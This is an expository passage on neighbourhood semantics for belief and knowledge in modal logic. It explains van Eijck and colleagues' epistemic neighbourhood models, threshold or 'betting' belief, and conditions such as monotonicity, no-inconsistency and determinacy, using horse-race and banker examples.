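# Neighbourhood semantics for belief and knowledge: monotonicity, no-inconsistency and determinacy

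## Worlds, propositions and neighbourhoods

Neighbourhood semantics is a method in modal logic, the branch of logic that studies expressions such as "necessarily", "the agent knows that" and "the agent believes that". A neighbourhood model of belief consists of a set of possible situations and, for each situation, a list of the propositions the agent believes there. Dana Scott and Richard Montague independently devised the method around 1970. It generalises the better-known relational models, in which a relation between situations determines everything an agent believes.

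Relational models build in strong assumptions about believers, for example that anyone who believes two propositions also believes their conjunction. A list of the propositions an agent believes builds in almost none, so a logician who uses such lists can choose which assumptions to add. For models that treat belief alongside knowledge, van Eijck and Li (2017), in *Conditional Belief, Knowledge and Probability*, name three: monotonicity (an agent believes whatever she knows to follow from something she believes), no-inconsistency (she never believes the impossible) and determinacy (she never believes both a proposition and its complement).

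### Propositions as sets of worlds

A possible world is one way things might be, complete in every respect that the model covers. In *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, Van Eijck and Renne (2014) use the example of a race between three horses, which needs three worlds: horse 1 wins in w₁, horse 2 in w₂ and horse 3 in w₃. W is the set of all three. The worlds leave out the weather because it makes no difference to the example.

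A proposition is the set of worlds at which it is true. "Horse 1 or horse 3 wins" is the set {w₁, w₃}. Montague (1970), in *Pragmatics and Intensional Logic*, instead treats a proposition as a function that assigns true or false to each "point of reference", such as a world or a moment. The two definitions are equivalent, since the points assigned "true" form the set. Three worlds yield eight propositions, ranging from the empty set ∅, which is true at no world and represents the impossible, to W, which is true at every world.

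Logical relations between propositions then become relations between sets. X entails Y when every world in X is also in Y, written X ⊆ Y. For example, "horse 1 wins", {w₁}, entails "horse 1 or horse 3 wins", {w₁, w₃}. The conjunction of X and Y is their intersection, X ∩ Y. If the winner is horse 1 or horse 3, and also horse 2 or horse 3, then horse 3 wins, since {w₁, w₃} ∩ {w₂, w₃} = {w₃}. The disjunction of X and Y is their union, X ∪ Y. The negation of X is the set of worlds not in X, so the negation of {w₁} is {w₂, w₃}.

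A model's valuation assigns each basic sentence a proposition, the set of worlds where the sentence is true. The set operations then determine which propositions compound sentences express. In this framework, different sentences can express the same proposition. For example, "horse 1 loses" and "horse 2 or horse 3 wins" both express {w₂, w₃}.

### Knowledge cells

The standard model of knowledge adds a relation that links each world to the worlds the agent cannot tell apart from it. Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) introduced worlds as alternatives that an agent's information leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces the indistinguishability reading to Robert Aumann (1976) and Daniel Lehmann (1984), and illustrates it with Zoe, who can hear her yard but cannot see it. Because the hen always clucks and the dog never barks, Zoe can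 tell whether there is a hen in the yard, but she cannot tell a world with a hen and a dog from a world with a hen and no dog.

Indistinguishability is reflexive, because no information separates a world from itself. It is symmetric, because if Zoe cannot tell w from v, she cannot tell v from w. It is also assumed to be transitive, so if she cannot tell w from v and cannot tell v from u, she cannot tell w from u. A relation with all three properties is an equivalence relation, and it divides W into groups that do not overlap. The group that contains w is the agent's knowledge cell at w, written [w]. Zoe's four worlds fall into two cells, one with the hen and one without.

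The agent knows X at w when X holds throughout her cell, i.e. when [w] ⊆ X. Van Eijck and Renne vary the horse race so that the agent can tell a win by horse 3 from the other outcomes. Her cells are now {w₁, w₂} and {w₃}. At w₁ she knows that horse 1 or horse 2 wins, because this is true at both worlds in her cell. She does not know that horse 1 wins, because w₂ is also in the cell. It is convenient to take complements within a cell, so the complement of X at w is [w] − X, the set of worlds in the cell that are not in X. At w₁ the complement of {w₁} is {w₂}, since she has ruled out w₃.

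Write Kφ for "the agent knows that φ". Knowledge cells make the following principles true in every model, whatever the worlds are like:

- Truth, Kφ → φ. The world w belongs to its own cell, so whatever holds throughout the cell holds at w.
- Closure, K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ). If φ holds throughout the cell, and ψ holds wherever in the cell φ does, then ψ holds throughout the cell.
- Positive introspection, Kφ → KKφ. All worlds in a cell have the same cell, so if φ holds throughout it, the agent knows φ at each of them.
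- Negative introspection, ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ. If φ fails somewhere in the cell, then at every world of the cell the agent fails to know φ.

Together with the rule that the agent knows every logical truth, these principles make up the logic S5. Bezhanishvili and van der Hoek point out in *Structures for Epistemic Logic* that positive introspection follows from the other principles.

S5 is far too strong as a description of human knowers. Bezhanishvili and van der Hoek illustrate the strength of closure with someone who knows what day of the week it is today and can always work out the next day's name from the current one. By repeated closure, this person already knows the weekday of 25 August 6034. Hintikka rejected negative introspection. On his view, a state in which the agent has learned more is an alternative to her present state, but her present state is not an alternative to the better-informed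 one, so the relation is not symmetric. Timothy Williamson argues against positive introspection for knowledge that rests on slightly inexact observation. Van Eijck and his co-authors still use S5 in their models. For van Eijck and Renne, knowing a proposition means giving it probability 1, and S5 follows from that definition. It seems best to read [w] as a record of what the agent's information excludes, and to leave open whether any real person has drawn all the consequences.

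### Belief as a second relation

The usual model of belief is built like the model of knowledge. It adds a second relation, from each world w to the worlds compatible with what the agent believes at w. Logicians call these worlds doxastically accessible, and R(w) is the set of them. The formula Bφ, read "the agent believes that φ", is true at w when φ is true at every world in R(w).

The model allows for false belief because the set R(w) need not contain w. Suppose R(w) = {w₁} at all three worlds of the race. The agent then believes at every world that horse 1 will win, which is true at w₁ and false at w₂ and w₃.

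The most popular logic for this kind of belief is KD45, whose name lists its principles. K is closure, as for knowledge, and 4 and 5 are the two introspection principles with B in place of the knowledge operator. D replaces truth with consistency, so that if the agent believes φ, she does not believe ¬φ. D, 4 and 5 each correspond to a property of the relation. D requires that R(w) is never empty, and 4 and 5 jointly require that R(v) = R(w) for every world v in R(w). S5 for knowledge is commonly paired with KD45 for belief, though here too some disagree. Wolfgang Lenzen, for instance, objects to positive introspection for belief.

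Another natural way to formulate consistency is that the agent never believes a contradiction. In a relational model this is equivalent to D. If R(w) is empty, every proposition holds vacuously throughout it, so the agent believes everything, including contradictions. If R(w) has at least one member, no contradiction is true at that world, and neither are both φ and ¬φ, so the agent can't believe a contradiction or believe both φ and ¬φ. The equivalence depends on the relation and fails for arbitrary lists of propositions.

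Closure under conjunction takes two lines to prove:

1. If the agent believes X and believes Y at w, then R(w) ⊆ X and R(w) ⊆ Y.
2. Hence R(w) ⊆ X ∩ Y, which means that she believes X ∩ Y.

The proof uses no special properties of the relation, so the agent conjoins her beliefs even if we give up D, 4 or 5. Equally short proofs show that she also believes W and everything that any of her beliefs entails. Lismont and Mongin (1994), in *A non-minimal but very weak axiomatization of common belief*, describe such consequences of the relational approach as "heavy and questionable epistemic assumptions". Conjunction matters most for what follows, since it conflicts with any account on which belief is high probability short of certainty.

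### From a relation to a list

Montague arrived at the more general framework through joint work with Charles Howard on the logic of tense and context. He wanted a single treatment of all operators that turn one sentence into another, such as "necessarily", "it has been the case that" and "it is probable to at least the degree one-half that". He interpreted each operator as a relation between a point of reference and a set of points. The sentence "operator φ" is true at a point i when i stands in that relation to the set of points where φ is true.

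For the past tense this is more machinery than necessary, because a relation between pairs of moments ("earlier than") will do. Montague took from Scott an example for which it will not, the present progressive, as in "Jones is leaving". On Scott's analysis, φ is in progress at moment i when φ is true throughout some open interval that contains i. (An open interval is a stretch of time without its end points, so it extends at least a little to both sides of i.)

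Suppose a relation between moments gave the same results, so that φ is in progress at i exactly when φ is true at every moment in some fixed set R(i). Then R(i) would have to fit inside every open interval around i, and i is the only moment that lies in all of them. A sentence true only at i would therefore count as in progress at i, but on Scott's analysis it does not.

The word "neighbourhood" comes from topology, where a neighbourhood of a point is a set that includes some open region around it. Pacuit, in *Neighborhood Semantics, Lecture 1*, traces the idea to J. McKinsey and Alfred Tarski's *The Algebra of Topology* (1944). Most later uses no longer involve a notion of distance, and a neighbourhood is simply a member of some distinguished collection of sets.

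A neighbourhood function N assigns to each world w a collection N(w) of sets of worlds, and the agent believes X at w when X is a member of N(w). Pacuit (2007), in *Neighborhood Semantics for Modal Logic*, describes this as the simplest possible procedure, which is to list at each world the propositions that count as believed (or known, or necessary). Lismont and Mongin call N(w) the agent's "system of belief" at w. Bezhanishvili and van der Hoek read N(w) more psychologically, treating each set in it as one of the agent's "frames of mind". For example, someone may want an academic career in one frame of mind and want to get rich in another, without ever combining the two.

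According to Pacuit, for about fifteen years after Krister Segerberg's 1971 essay set out the basic theory, logicians studied these systems mainly for their mathematical interest, because the systems lacked applications and it was not intuitively clear what the neighbourhoods were for. Belief is one of the applications that came later.

### Which lists come from relations

Every relational model has an equivalent neighbourhood model. Given the set R(w) of accessible worlds, let N(w) contain every proposition that is true throughout R(w):

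N(w) = {X : R(w) ⊆ X}

In the race, the agent with R(w) = {w₁} receives the list {w₁}, {w₁, w₂}, {w₁, w₃}, W. If she is undecided between the first two horses, so that R(w) = {w₁, w₂}, her list shrinks to {w₁, w₂} and W. Each list consists of its strongest member and everything that member entails. Pacuit calls such collections augmented and proves that they are exactly the ones that relations generate. Intersecting all the members of an augmented list recovers R(w).

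Most lists do not come from a relation. With three worlds, there are eight propositions and so 2⁸ = 256 possible lists at each world. Only eight of these come from a relation, one for each choice of R(w).

Pacuit gives a two-world model that no relation can produce. Its worlds are w and v, and N(w) contains just {w} and {v}. At w the agent believes the proposition true only at w and the proposition true only at v, but not their conjunction, ∅. For a relation R to produce both beliefs, R(w) would have to be a subset of both {w} and {v}, so it would be empty. The agent would then believe every proposition, including ∅, which is not in N(w).

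This agent believes two propositions that contradict each other outright, which may make the example look like a curiosity. The horse race supplies a more sensible one. Let the agent's list at every world contain the propositions that are true at two or more of the three worlds:

N(w) = {{w₁, w₂}, {w₁, w₃}, {w₂, w₃}, W}

She believes of each horse that it will lose, as people often do before an open race. She does not believe that they will all lose, and she does not believe any proposition together with its complement. Again no relation fits, because R(w) would have to lie inside all three of the two-world sets, and no world belongs to all three.

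Only the failure of conjunction keeps this list from being relational. Pacuit shows that when W is finite, a list comes from a relation if it contains W, everything its members entail, and the intersection of any two of its members. The race list meets the first two requirements but not the third, since {w₁, w₂} and {w₁, w₃} are on it and {w₁} is not. In infinite models these requirements are not enough. Scott's progressive satisfies all three but does not come from a relation, because the intersection of infinitely many intervals can be a single moment, which is not itself an interval.

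### What holds for every list

The lists so far have been fairly orderly, but the definition of a neighbourhood function allows N(w) to be any set of propositions. If N(w) is {{w₁}}, the agent believes that horse 1 wins but does not believe that horse 1 or horse 3 wins. If N(w) is empty, she believes nothing. If N(w) is {∅}, she believes only the impossible proposition.

Neighbourhood models still impose one constraint on belief. If φ and ψ are true at exactly the same worlds, the agent believes both or neither, because belief depends only on whether that set of worlds is on the list. For example, an agent who believes that horse 1 loses also believes that horse 2 or horse 3 wins, because both sentences are true at exactly the worlds in {w₂, w₃}. The corresponding rule is that if φ and ψ are provably equivalent, so are Bφ and Bψ. Lismont and Mongin note that this rule is the only principle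 about belief in the minimal logic for neighbourhood models, which is called E.

The rule is weak compared with S5 or KD45, but it is still demanding. All logical truths hold at every world, so they all express the single proposition W, and an agent who believes one of them believes the rest, including any that nobody has yet proved. If the truths of arithmetic also hold at every world, an agent who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 also believes, of every prime number, that it is prime. Bezhanishvili and van der Hoek report that some logicians count the rule as another form of logical omniscience, the unrealistic assumption that agents see all the logical consequences of what they believe. The objection is fair, but no choice of list can answer it, because the problem comes from treating propositions as sets of worlds. Distinguishing equivalent beliefs requires a finer notion of proposition.

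Pacuit matches each of the other principles that relations impose to a property of the list. An agent who believes a conjunction also believes its parts exactly when the list contains everything that its members entail. An agent who believes the parts also believes the conjunction exactly when the list contains the intersections of its members. The agent believes logical truths exactly when W is on the list. Adding all three principles to E gives K, the weakest logic of relational models, and adding only some of them gives a logic between E and K. Van Eijck and Renne work with such an intermediate logic. Their epistemic neighbourhood model keeps the knowledge cells of S5 and represents belief by a list whose members all lie inside the agent's cell.

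## How a neighbourhood model represents belief

An epistemic neighbourhood model is a quadruple (W, ~, N, V). W is a non-empty set of worlds, ~ relates worlds that the agent cannot tell apart, and V is the valuation. These three components make up the S5 model of knowledge. The neighbourhood function N adds belief by assigning each world w a list N(w), whose members are called the neighbourhoods of w.

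Van Eijck and Renne introduced these models in 2014 for one agent and finitely many worlds. Two years later van Eijck and Renne, in *Update, Probability, Knowledge and Belief*, dropped the limit on the number of worlds and gave each of several agents a relation and a neighbourhood function of her own. Three conditions tie an agent's list to her cell:

- (c) Every member of N(w) is a subset of [w].
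- (n) [w] is a member of N(w).
- (a) If v is in [w], then N(v) = N(w).

Condition (c) keeps worlds that the agent has ruled out from appearing in her beliefs. The rule for belief sentences therefore looks only at the part of a proposition that lies inside the cell. Write ⟦φ⟧ for the set of worlds where φ is true. Then

Bφ is true at w exactly when [w] ∩ ⟦φ⟧ is a member of N(w).

The agent who can tell a win by horse 3 from the other outcomes has the cell {w₁, w₂} at w₁. "Horse 1 or horse 3 wins" is true at w₁ and w₃, but {w₁, w₃} cannot be on her list because w₃ is outside her cell. She believes the sentence if {w₁} is on the list, which is also the condition for her to believe that horse 1 wins. In general, if an agent in these models knows that two sentences are equivalent, she believes both or neither. The minimal logic E does not require this.

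Condition (n) ensures that she believes whatever she knows. If Kφ is true at w, then φ is true throughout [w], so [w] ∩ ⟦φ⟧ = [w], which is on the list by (n). In particular, she believes every logical truth. Without (n), the list could be empty.

### Knowing what one believes

Condition (a) gives the agent complete knowledge of her own beliefs. Suppose that Bφ is true at w.

1. By the rule for belief, [w] ∩ ⟦φ⟧ is in N(w).
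2. Let v be any world in [w]. Then [v] = [w], and N(v) = N(w) by (a).
3. So [v] ∩ ⟦φ⟧ is in N(v), which makes Bφ true at v.
4. Since v could be any world in the cell, Bφ is true throughout it, and KBφ is true at w.

This proves Bφ → KBφ. If Bφ is false at w, the same steps, with "is not in" replacing "is in", show that Bφ is false throughout the cell, which proves ¬Bφ → K¬Bφ.

Without (a), an agent can fail to know whether she believes something. Let w₁ and w₂ form one cell, with N(w₁) = {{w₁}, {w₁, w₂}} and N(w₂) = {{w₁, w₂}}, and let horse 1 win only at w₁. At w₁ the agent believes that horse 1 wins, and at w₂ she does not. Since she cannot tell the two worlds apart, she does not know whether she believes it. Some real people probably don't know whether they believe certain things, and (a) excludes them.

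The two principles are stronger than their KD45 counterparts, which give the agent only beliefs about her beliefs. The weaker principles follow from the stronger ones because, by (n), she believes whatever she knows. Anyone who rejects Bφ → BBφ must therefore give up (a) or (n).

Under (a), the set of worlds in [w] at which Bφ is true is either [w] or ∅. If the agent believes that she believes φ, this set is on her list. Provided that ∅ is not on the list, the set is [w], so she does believe φ. These agents are therefore never wrong about their own beliefs, though they can be wrong about other things, such as horses.

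In van Eijck and Li's version, (a) holds by definition. They start from the lists and let two worlds belong to the same cell when the agent's lists at both are identical. (Their lists also cover what she would believe on various suppositions, which makes them fine-grained enough for the purpose.)

### The three further conditions

Most of what is distinctive about these models comes from monotonicity (m), no-inconsistency (ni) and determinacy (d). A count for three worlds in a single cell gives some idea of how many neighbourhood functions each group of conditions rules out. Each world has 256 possible lists, so there are 256³, or about 16.8 million, functions. Condition (a) requires the same list at all three worlds, which leaves 256. Condition (n) puts W on the list, which leaves 128. Adding (m), (ni) and (d) leaves 11.

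Of these 11 lists, seven come from a relation, one for each non-empty set of accessible worlds. In each of the other four, the agent has two beliefs whose conjunction she does not believe. One of the four consists of W and all three two-world propositions, and each of the other three consists of W and exactly two of them. So with only three worlds, epistemic neighbourhood models that meet all the conditions represent just four kinds of believer that relational models do not.

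### Two rules for reading the list

In *Varieties of Belief and Probability* (2015), van Eijck uses a second rule for belief sentences, under which Bφ is true at w when φ is true throughout at least one neighbourhood, that is, when some X in N(w) satisfies X ⊆ ⟦φ⟧. Van Eijck and Li use the same rule for beliefs under a supposition. Areces and Figueira, in *Which Semantics for Neighbourhood Semantics?* (2009), call this second rule loose and the first one strict. They describe the strict rule as more widely used and trace the loose one to articles by Johan van Benthem.

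The two rules agree in every model that satisfies (c) and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that if X ∈ N(w) and X ⊆ Y ⊆ [w], then Y ∈ N(w).

- Suppose Bφ is true at w by the strict rule. Then [w] ∩ ⟦φ⟧ is a neighbourhood, and it lies inside ⟦φ⟧, so Bφ is true by the loose rule. This direction does not need monotonicity.
- Suppose Bφ is true at w by the loose rule. Then some neighbourhood X lies inside ⟦φ⟧. By (c), X also lies inside [w], so X ⊆ [w] ∩ ⟦φ⟧ ⊆ [w]. By monotonicity, [w] ∩ ⟦φ⟧ is a neighbourhood, and Bφ is true by the strict rule.

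The argument assumes that φ is true at the same worlds under both rules. This is guaranteed when φ contains no belief operator. One can then apply the argument to sentences with one layer of belief, then two, and so on.

Without monotonicity the rules can come apart. Areces and Figueira show this with a model of two worlds, 1 and 2, in which the only neighbourhood of 1 is {2} and a sentence p is true at both worlds. At world 1 the agent believes p by the loose rule, since {2} lies inside {1, 2}, but not by the strict rule, since {1, 2} is not on the list. Their model breaks condition (n), but the horse race supplies one that does not. Let all three worlds form one cell, with the same list at each:

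N(w) = {{w₁}, W}

This list meets (c), (n), (a), no-inconsistency and determinacy. It fails only monotonicity, because {w₁} is on it and {w₁, w₃} is not. Under the strict rule, the agent believes that horse 1 wins but does not believe that horse 1 or horse 3 wins. Under the loose rule, she believes both. When (n) holds and ∅ is not on the list, monotonicity can fail only if there are at least three worlds. With two worlds, the only proposition weaker than {w₁} is W, which is already on the list.

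Under the strict rule, the list is a complete record of the agent's beliefs. Under the loose rule, it may contain only some of them, because the agent also believes everything that any single member of the list entails within the cell. Areces and Figueira prove that applying the loose rule to a list has the same effect as adding every proposition that some member entails and then applying the strict rule. The loose rule therefore makes belief monotonic even when the list is not.

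The choice of rule also affects what the other conditions guarantee about belief. Consider the list {{w₁}, {w₂}, W}. It satisfies determinacy, since it contains neither {w₂, w₃}, the complement of {w₁}, nor {w₁, w₃}, the complement of {w₂}. Under the loose rule, however, the agent believes both that horse 2 wins, because of {w₂}, and that horse 2 loses, because {w₁} lies inside {w₁, w₃}. Determinacy of the list therefore does not guarantee determinacy of belief under that rule. The strict rule seems safer whenever monotonicity is in doubt, because it makes each condition on the list a condition on what the agent believes.

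### Where the list comes from

The definition does not specify where N(w) comes from. A modeller can write the list down directly or derive it from a doxastic relation. The list can also represent evidence instead of belief. Van Eijck notes that researchers who use neighbourhoods for conflicting and inconclusive evidence drop monotonicity. This is reasonable, because a person may have evidence for a proposition without having separate evidence for each of its consequences.

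The source that van Eijck and his co-authors have in mind is probability. Start with a probability measure P on W that gives every world a positive probability. At w the agent's probability for X is her probability conditional on what she knows there:

P_w(X) = P(X ∩ [w]) / P([w])

Because every world has positive probability, P_w(X) is 1 exactly when X contains all of [w]. Knowledge therefore coincides with certainty. An agent who is certain that horse 3 will lose has a cell without w₃, so no world needs to have probability zero.

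Now fix a number t, with ½ ≤ t < 1, and put on the list every proposition within the cell whose probability is above t:

N(w) = {X ⊆ [w] : P_w(X) > t}

This is threshold belief. It also goes by the name Lockean belief, after John Locke, who connected belief in a proposition with the degree of one's confidence in it. With t = ½ it is betting belief, on which the agent believes whatever is more probable than its complement. (For t below ½ she could believe a proposition and its complement at once, which is why van Eijck and Renne set such thresholds aside.)

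Every list of this kind meets the three conditions that tie it to the cell. It meets (c) by definition, (n) because P_w([w]) = 1 > t, and (a) because worlds in the same cell have the same conditional probabilities.

Van Eijck and Renne give an example with two bankers, i and j, who are thinking of buying stock in three firms, a, b and c, that are involved in a takeover bid. Exactly one firm will win. Banker i puts the firms' chances at 3 : 2 : 1, which makes the probabilities ½, ⅓ and ⅙. Banker j puts them at 1 : 2 : 1, which makes them ¼, ½ and ¼. Call the three worlds a, b and c after the winner, and suppose that neither banker can rule any of them out. With t = ½ the lists are:

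- N_i = {{a, b}, {a, c}, {a, b, c}}
- N_j = {{a, b}, {b, c}, {a, b, c}}

So i believes that b will lose, and j believes that a will lose. Neither banker believes of any particular firm that it will win, since neither gives any firm a probability above ½. A higher threshold shortens the lists. At t = ⅔, {a, c} drops off i's list because its probability is exactly ⅔, and at t = ⅚ only the whole cell remains.

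In the second version of the example, banker j has inside knowledge about firm c and can tell whether it will win. The cells for j are now {a, b} and {c}. Within {a, b}, the probabilities of a and b are still in the ratio 1 : 2 but now sum to 1, so a has ⅓ and b has ⅔. At worlds a and b, j's list is {{b}, {a, b}}, and j believes that b will win. At world c, the list is {{c}}.

Some people's uncertainty does not fit a single probability measure. Guallart (2024), in *Modal Semantics for Reasoning with Probability and Uncertainty*, considers Ann, who thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is at least 50% but has no definite figure in mind. Guallart represents such states with belief functions, which assign each proposition a lower bound on its probability, and gives the agent a separate list of propositions for each level of probability. The lists are nested, so a proposition on the list for one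 level is also on the list for every lower level.

In the horse race, suppose an agent gives horse 1 a chance of 0.4 and has no view on how the remaining 0.6 divides between the other two. The probability that horse 1 or horse 2 wins could then be as low as 0.4, because horse 2 might have no chance. The same holds for horses 1 and 3. If she believes only what has a lower bound above ½, her list is {{w₂, w₃}, W}. She believes that horse 1 will lose and has no opinion about the other two. If she had split the 0.6 evenly, all three pairs would have had probabilities above ½, and she would have believed of each horse that it would lose.

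### Belief as willingness to bet

In their 2014 paper van Eijck and Renne sum up threshold belief in the motto "belief is willingness to bet". Suppose the agent stakes p dollars on φ and collects q dollars if φ is true. The q dollars include her stake, so her net gain is q − p if she wins, and she loses p otherwise. Her expected gain is

(q − p)·P(φ) − p·(1 − P(φ)) = q·P(φ) − p

This is positive exactly when P(φ) > p/q. If the threshold is t = p/q, the agent believes φ exactly when she expects to profit from the bet. For t = ½ the bet is at even money, for example a stake of $1 to collect $2. For t = 9/10 she stakes $9 to collect $10, a bet worth taking only if she is very confident. (Van Eijck and Renne also use the phrase "stakes p to win q". If q were the net winnings, the break-even probability would be p/(p + q) instead.)

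Banker i assigns a probability of ½ to firm a winning, so a bet on a at 1:1 odds has an expected gain of zero. Van Eijck and Renne describe i as willing to take this bet, but by their definition i does not believe that a will win, because belief requires a probability above ½. Willingness to bet in the motto must therefore mean expecting a gain, not just expecting to break even.

The motto also assumes an agent who cares only about expected money. A cautious person may refuse a bet on something she thinks probable, particularly when the stake is large. The person offering the bet may also know more than she does, as van Eijck illustrates with the bankers. If i knows that j has inside knowledge about firm c, i would be unwise to bet against j on the basis of i's own probabilities. When c is going to win, j is certain that a will lose and will bet against a at any odds. If j offers such a bet,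 i should conclude that c will win.

These objections apply to the motto as an account of how people behave, but they do not affect the formal definitions. Van Eijck and Renne invite readers who dislike the belief-and-betting reading to take Bφ to mean only that φ has high probability.

### The three-horse race

The race with equal chances brings these definitions together. All three worlds form one cell, each has probability ⅓, and t is ½. A single world has probability ⅓, two worlds have ⅔ and the whole cell has 1, so at every world betting belief gives the list from earlier that no relation can produce:

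N(w) = {{w₁, w₂}, {w₁, w₃}, {w₂, w₃}, W}

It contains the whole cell and is the same throughout the cell, as (n) and (a) require. It also satisfies monotonicity, no-inconsistency and determinacy. The sentences h₁, h₂ and h₃ mean "horse 1 wins", "horse 2 wins" and "horse 3 wins".

| Sentence | Worlds where it is true | Probability | Does she believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ ∨ h₂ ∨ h₃ | W | 1 | yes |
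| h₁ ∨ h₂ | {w₁, w₂} | ⅔ | yes |
| ¬h₁ | {w₂, w₃} | ⅔ | yes |
| h₁ | {w₁} | ⅓ | no |
| ¬h₁ ∧ ¬h₂ | {w₃} | ⅓ | no |
| ¬h₁ → h₂ | {w₁, w₂} | ⅔ | yes |
| ¬h₁ ∧ ¬h₂ ∧ ¬h₃ | ∅ | 0 | no |
| B¬h₁ | W | 1 | yes |
| Bh₁ | ∅ | 0 | no |

There is no pair of horses that she believes will both lose, since that would be the same as believing that the third will win. She believes that horse 1 will lose, and that if horse 1 loses then horse 2 wins, but she does not believe that horse 2 wins. The last two rows reflect condition (a). B¬h₁ is true at every world, so she knows that she believes horse 1 will lose, and Bh₁ is true at no world, so she knows that she does not believe horse 1 will win.

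Whichever horse wins, exactly one of the beliefs ¬h₁, ¬h₂ and ¬h₃ is false. She is in a position to know this, because she knows that one of the three will win. Even so, betting on all three beliefs earns her a sure profit. If she stakes $1 to collect $2 on each, she pays $3 and collects $4, because exactly two of the horses will lose. She declines a bet on a conjunction of these beliefs. If she staked $1 to collect $2 on horses 1 and 2 both losing, her expected gain would be 2 · ⅓ − 1, a loss of about 33 cents.

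The list stays the same for every threshold from ½ up to but not including ⅔. Once t reaches ⅔, the three pairs leave the list because their probability no longer exceeds the threshold. Only W remains, so she believes only what she knows.

### Origins of the model

Logicians studied an operator for "probably" well before they gave it neighbourhood models. John Burgess's *Probability Logic* (1969) added such an operator to S5, and van Eijck and Renne describe their calculus of betting belief as an extension of one that Burgess proposed. Terrence Fine's *Theories of Probability* (1973) lists a few axioms for "probably" in the chapter *Logical (Conditional) Probability*. Under these axioms, a proposition of the form "p or not p" is always probable, p and not-p are never both probable, and whatever a probable proposition entails is also probable. The second and third axioms correspond to determinacy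 and monotonicity, but they are about probability and do not mention an agent.

In *Glauben, Wissen und Wahrscheinlichkeit* ("Belief, Knowledge and Probability", 1980), Wolfgang Lenzen identified belief with probability above ½ and conviction (*Überzeugung*) with probability 1. Conviction can be false, because Lenzen allows the actual world to have probability zero. Van Eijck and Renne exclude worlds of probability zero, which turns conviction into knowledge. They credit Lenzen with the first complete logic for the threshold ½. Andreas Herzig (2003) defined belief in the same way, as P(φ) > P(¬φ), in a logic that also covers action.

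Neighbourhood models for high probability existed before 2014, and Guallart mentions one by Horacio Arló-Costa. Van Eijck and Renne's contribution was to combine the neighbourhoods with knowledge cells and work out how the resulting models relate to probability. In 2016 they proved that a short list of axioms yields exactly the sentences true in all models of their revised kind. Van Eijck and Li replaced the single list of neighbourhoods at each world with a separate list for every supposition the agent might make.

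The papers build different conditions into the definition of "epistemic neighbourhood model", so the term means something slightly different in each. They also use strong commitment (sc), a condition that betting belief satisfies but threshold belief with t above ½ can violate.

| Year | Conditions in the definition | Other conditions | Rule for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | (c), (n), (a), (m), (ni) | (d) and (sc) are optional | strict |
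| 2015 | (c), (n), (a), (ni) | (m), (d) and (sc) are optional | loose |
| 2016 | (c), (n), (a), (m), (d), (sc) | (ni) follows | strict |
| 2017 | (c), (d), (sc), and the same list for suppositions that the agent knows to be equivalent | (n), (a), (m) and (ni) follow | loose |

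## Why belief is bolder than knowledge

Every version of the epistemic neighbourhood model includes condition (c), by which all of an agent's neighbourhoods lie inside her knowledge cell. Van Eijck and Li support the condition with a short argument, which starts from the observation that belief is usually "bolder than knowledge":

1. Most people believe many things of which they are not sure.
2. An agent knows exactly those things of which she is certain.
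3. So every proposition that an agent believes is a subset of her knowledge cell.

"Bolder" here is best understood as "logically stronger". An agent knows X when [w] ⊆ X, so [w] is the strongest proposition she knows. A proposition that contains only some of the worlds in [w] is stronger, because it excludes worlds that her knowledge leaves open. In the race between three horses with equal chances, she knows only that one of the three will win. When she believes that horse 1 will lose, {w₂, w₃}, she excludes w₁. Unlike her knowledge, this belief can be false, because the actual world always belongs to [w] but may lie outside a smaller set, as it does here if horse 1 wins.

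Relational models also make belief bolder than knowledge. Bjorndahl and Sink (2026), in *A Semantics for Belief in Simplicial Complexes*, describe the usual method, which is to define belief using a subset of the worlds that the agent considers possible. She believes whatever holds throughout that subset, so every world in it is compatible with all her beliefs. An agent with a neighbourhood list can have bold beliefs that cannot all be true at the same world. In the race, one of her beliefs excludes w₁, another excludes w₂ and another w₃, and no world is compatible with all three.

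### From uncertainty to condition (c)

People do seem to believe things they are not sure of, at least in the everyday sense of "believe". Equating certainty with knowledge is more doubtful. People are sometimes certain of falsehoods, which nobody can know, and a nervous examinee may know the answer to a question without being sure of it. Van Eijck and Renne equate the two for convenience in their 2014 paper. This suits agents who are never certain of anything false.

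The conclusion does not follow even if we grant both premises. Suppose the agent believes X but is not certain of it. Then she does not know X, so at least one world in her cell is not in X. This does not imply that every world in X belongs to her cell.

The agent who can tell in advance whether horse 3 will win is a counterexample. Her cell at w₁ is {w₁, w₂}. She may believe that horse 1 or horse 3 will win without being sure of it, since for all she knows horse 2 will win. But the proposition she believes is {w₁, w₃}, which is not a subset of {w₁, w₂}.

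Tautologies are an even stronger example. "Horse 1 wins or horse 1 does not win" is true at every world, so it expresses W. The agent surely believes it, but W is not a subset of her cell, because she has ruled out w₃. If (c) applied to whole propositions, nobody who had ruled out even one world could believe a logical truth.

The premises do support a claim about the overlap [w] ∩ X. If she believes X without knowing it, the overlap leaves out part of her cell, so it is stronger than anything she knows. If she knows X, the overlap is the whole cell. So it seems best to read (c) as a convention for recording beliefs, under which the list contains the overlap of each believed proposition with the cell. For example, every tautology goes on the list as {w₁, w₂}. The rule for belief sentences fits this reading.

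The convention is not entirely innocent. It has the effect that an agent combines each of her beliefs with everything she knows:

(Bφ ∧ Kψ) → B(φ ∧ ψ)

If an agent knows ψ, then ψ is true throughout her cell, so φ and φ ∧ ψ have the same overlap with it. The agent with the cell {w₁, w₂} who believes that horse 1 or horse 3 will win must therefore believe that horse 1 will win. This is reasonable for a good reasoner, and conjoining a belief with a certainty does not lower the belief's probability, but a real person may never have connected the two thoughts. The principle is also much weaker than closure under conjunction, because it requires her to know one of the conjuncts.

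### What is known is believed

Van Eijck and his co-authors explain (c) differently in each of three papers, and none of the explanations is quite right.

Van Eijck and Renne (2014) write that the condition stops the agent from believing a proposition that she knows to be false. She knows that X is false only if X contains no world in her cell, but they say she knows this whenever X contains a world outside it. With the cell {w₁, w₂}, the proposition {w₁, w₃} contains the excluded world w₃ but is true at w₁, so she does not know that it is false. If X contains no world in her cell, the overlap is ∅, and no-inconsistency, the condition that ∅ is never a neighbourhood, prevents her from believing X.

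In 2016, van Eijck and Renne wrote instead that (c) ensures that "what is known is also believed". This principle holds in their models, but it does not follow from (c). Suppose all three worlds form one cell and the list at each world contains only the set {w₁, w₂}. This list satisfies (c), and the agent knows that one of the three horses will win, but she does not believe it because W is not on her list.

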